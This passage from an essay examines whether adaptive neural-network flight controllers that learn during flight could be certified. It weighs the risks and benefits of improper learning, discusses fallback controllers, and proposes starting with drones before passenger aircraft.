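The best argument for the current exclusion is that it keeps the aircraft in service the same as the one the manufacturer tested. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. If the model changes during a flight, that judgement no longer applies to it. Testing one aircraft would also provide less evidence about the rest, as with cars that learned separately. After an accident, investigators would need a record of what the network had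 learned by then.

The committee's caution about frozen models supports the same conclusion. If it is not yet ready to recommend a method for certifying a frozen network at levels A and B, it would be odd to start at those levels with a network that changes.

For gradual change, such as engine wear or a new airport, barring online learning has little downside. The manufacturer can retrain the model on the ground, which delays the improvement by weeks or months but gives engineers time to find bad data. How often the manufacturer can update the model depends on how quickly it can assure each version.

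An update next month, however, cannot help a crew who need to land a suddenly damaged aircraft now. Designers can prepare a frozen controller for the kinds of damage they think of. Alexander and colleagues hypothesized that learning in flight would do better, since it can respond to the damage that actually happens. The mixed results of the F-15 flights do not settle the question.

### Certifying it within limits

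Allowing some learning may be justified because a frozen controller can also lose an aircraft. Suppose damage that a conventional controller cannot handle destroys one aircraft per 10 million flight hours, and an adaptive controller would save half of those aircraft. That prevents 5 × 10⁻⁸ losses per hour. If improper learning causes 10⁻⁸ losses per hour, the adaptive controller still prevents five losses for each one it causes. But the rate of losses it causes is ten times the target for catastrophic failures, so it would fail certification.

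The two York arguments about overall risk lead to different conclusions about improper learning. Under one, the adaptive aircraft must be at least as safe as a conventional one in each region of its behaviour, so improper learning on a healthy aircraft would break the condition even if the total number of accidents fell. Under the other, the manufacturer must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the remaining risk must be tolerable, and the adaptive system must provide a benefit that no other technique could. This leaves room to accept some risk from improper learning in return for that benefit.

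That trade is hard to defend because the number of aircraft saved and the number lost are both uncertain. The first depends on assumptions about damage, and the second depends on faults that testers may not have imagined. If both estimates were out by a factor of ten, more aircraft could be lost than saved. A strict target for new hazards guards against optimistic estimates, although it also blocks some systems that would save lives.

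A manufacturer could reduce the uncertainty by capping the learned values and the commands, switching adaptation on only after strong evidence of damage, and keeping a verified fallback ready. It could also restore the approved values after every landing, so that wrong learning never outlasted a flight. The evidence would then have to cover what a network can learn in a few hours instead of twenty years. But restoring the values would also discard anything useful the network had learned about the particular aircraft, so it suits a controller meant for emergencies better than one that tracks wear.

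The fallback remains the hardest part to certify because, as the F-15 tests suggested, switching learning off is most dangerous when a damaged aircraft depends on it. The manufacturer would then need a fallback that works on the damaged aircraft, or would have to accept some risk for a chance to save the aircraft.

Passenger aircraft are therefore a poor place to begin. The FAA proposes gaining experience with AI first on experimental aircraft and small drones, where it tolerates more risk. It suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could make a small drone lose control. If a regulator accepted one loss of control in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer could support a claim to meet that rate with 3,000 hours of flight without a loss, which a hundred drones could fly in 30 hours each. Because every drone would be learning as it flew, the flights would test the learning rule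 and its limits under those conditions, and the manufacturer would have to repeat them after changing the rule or its limits.
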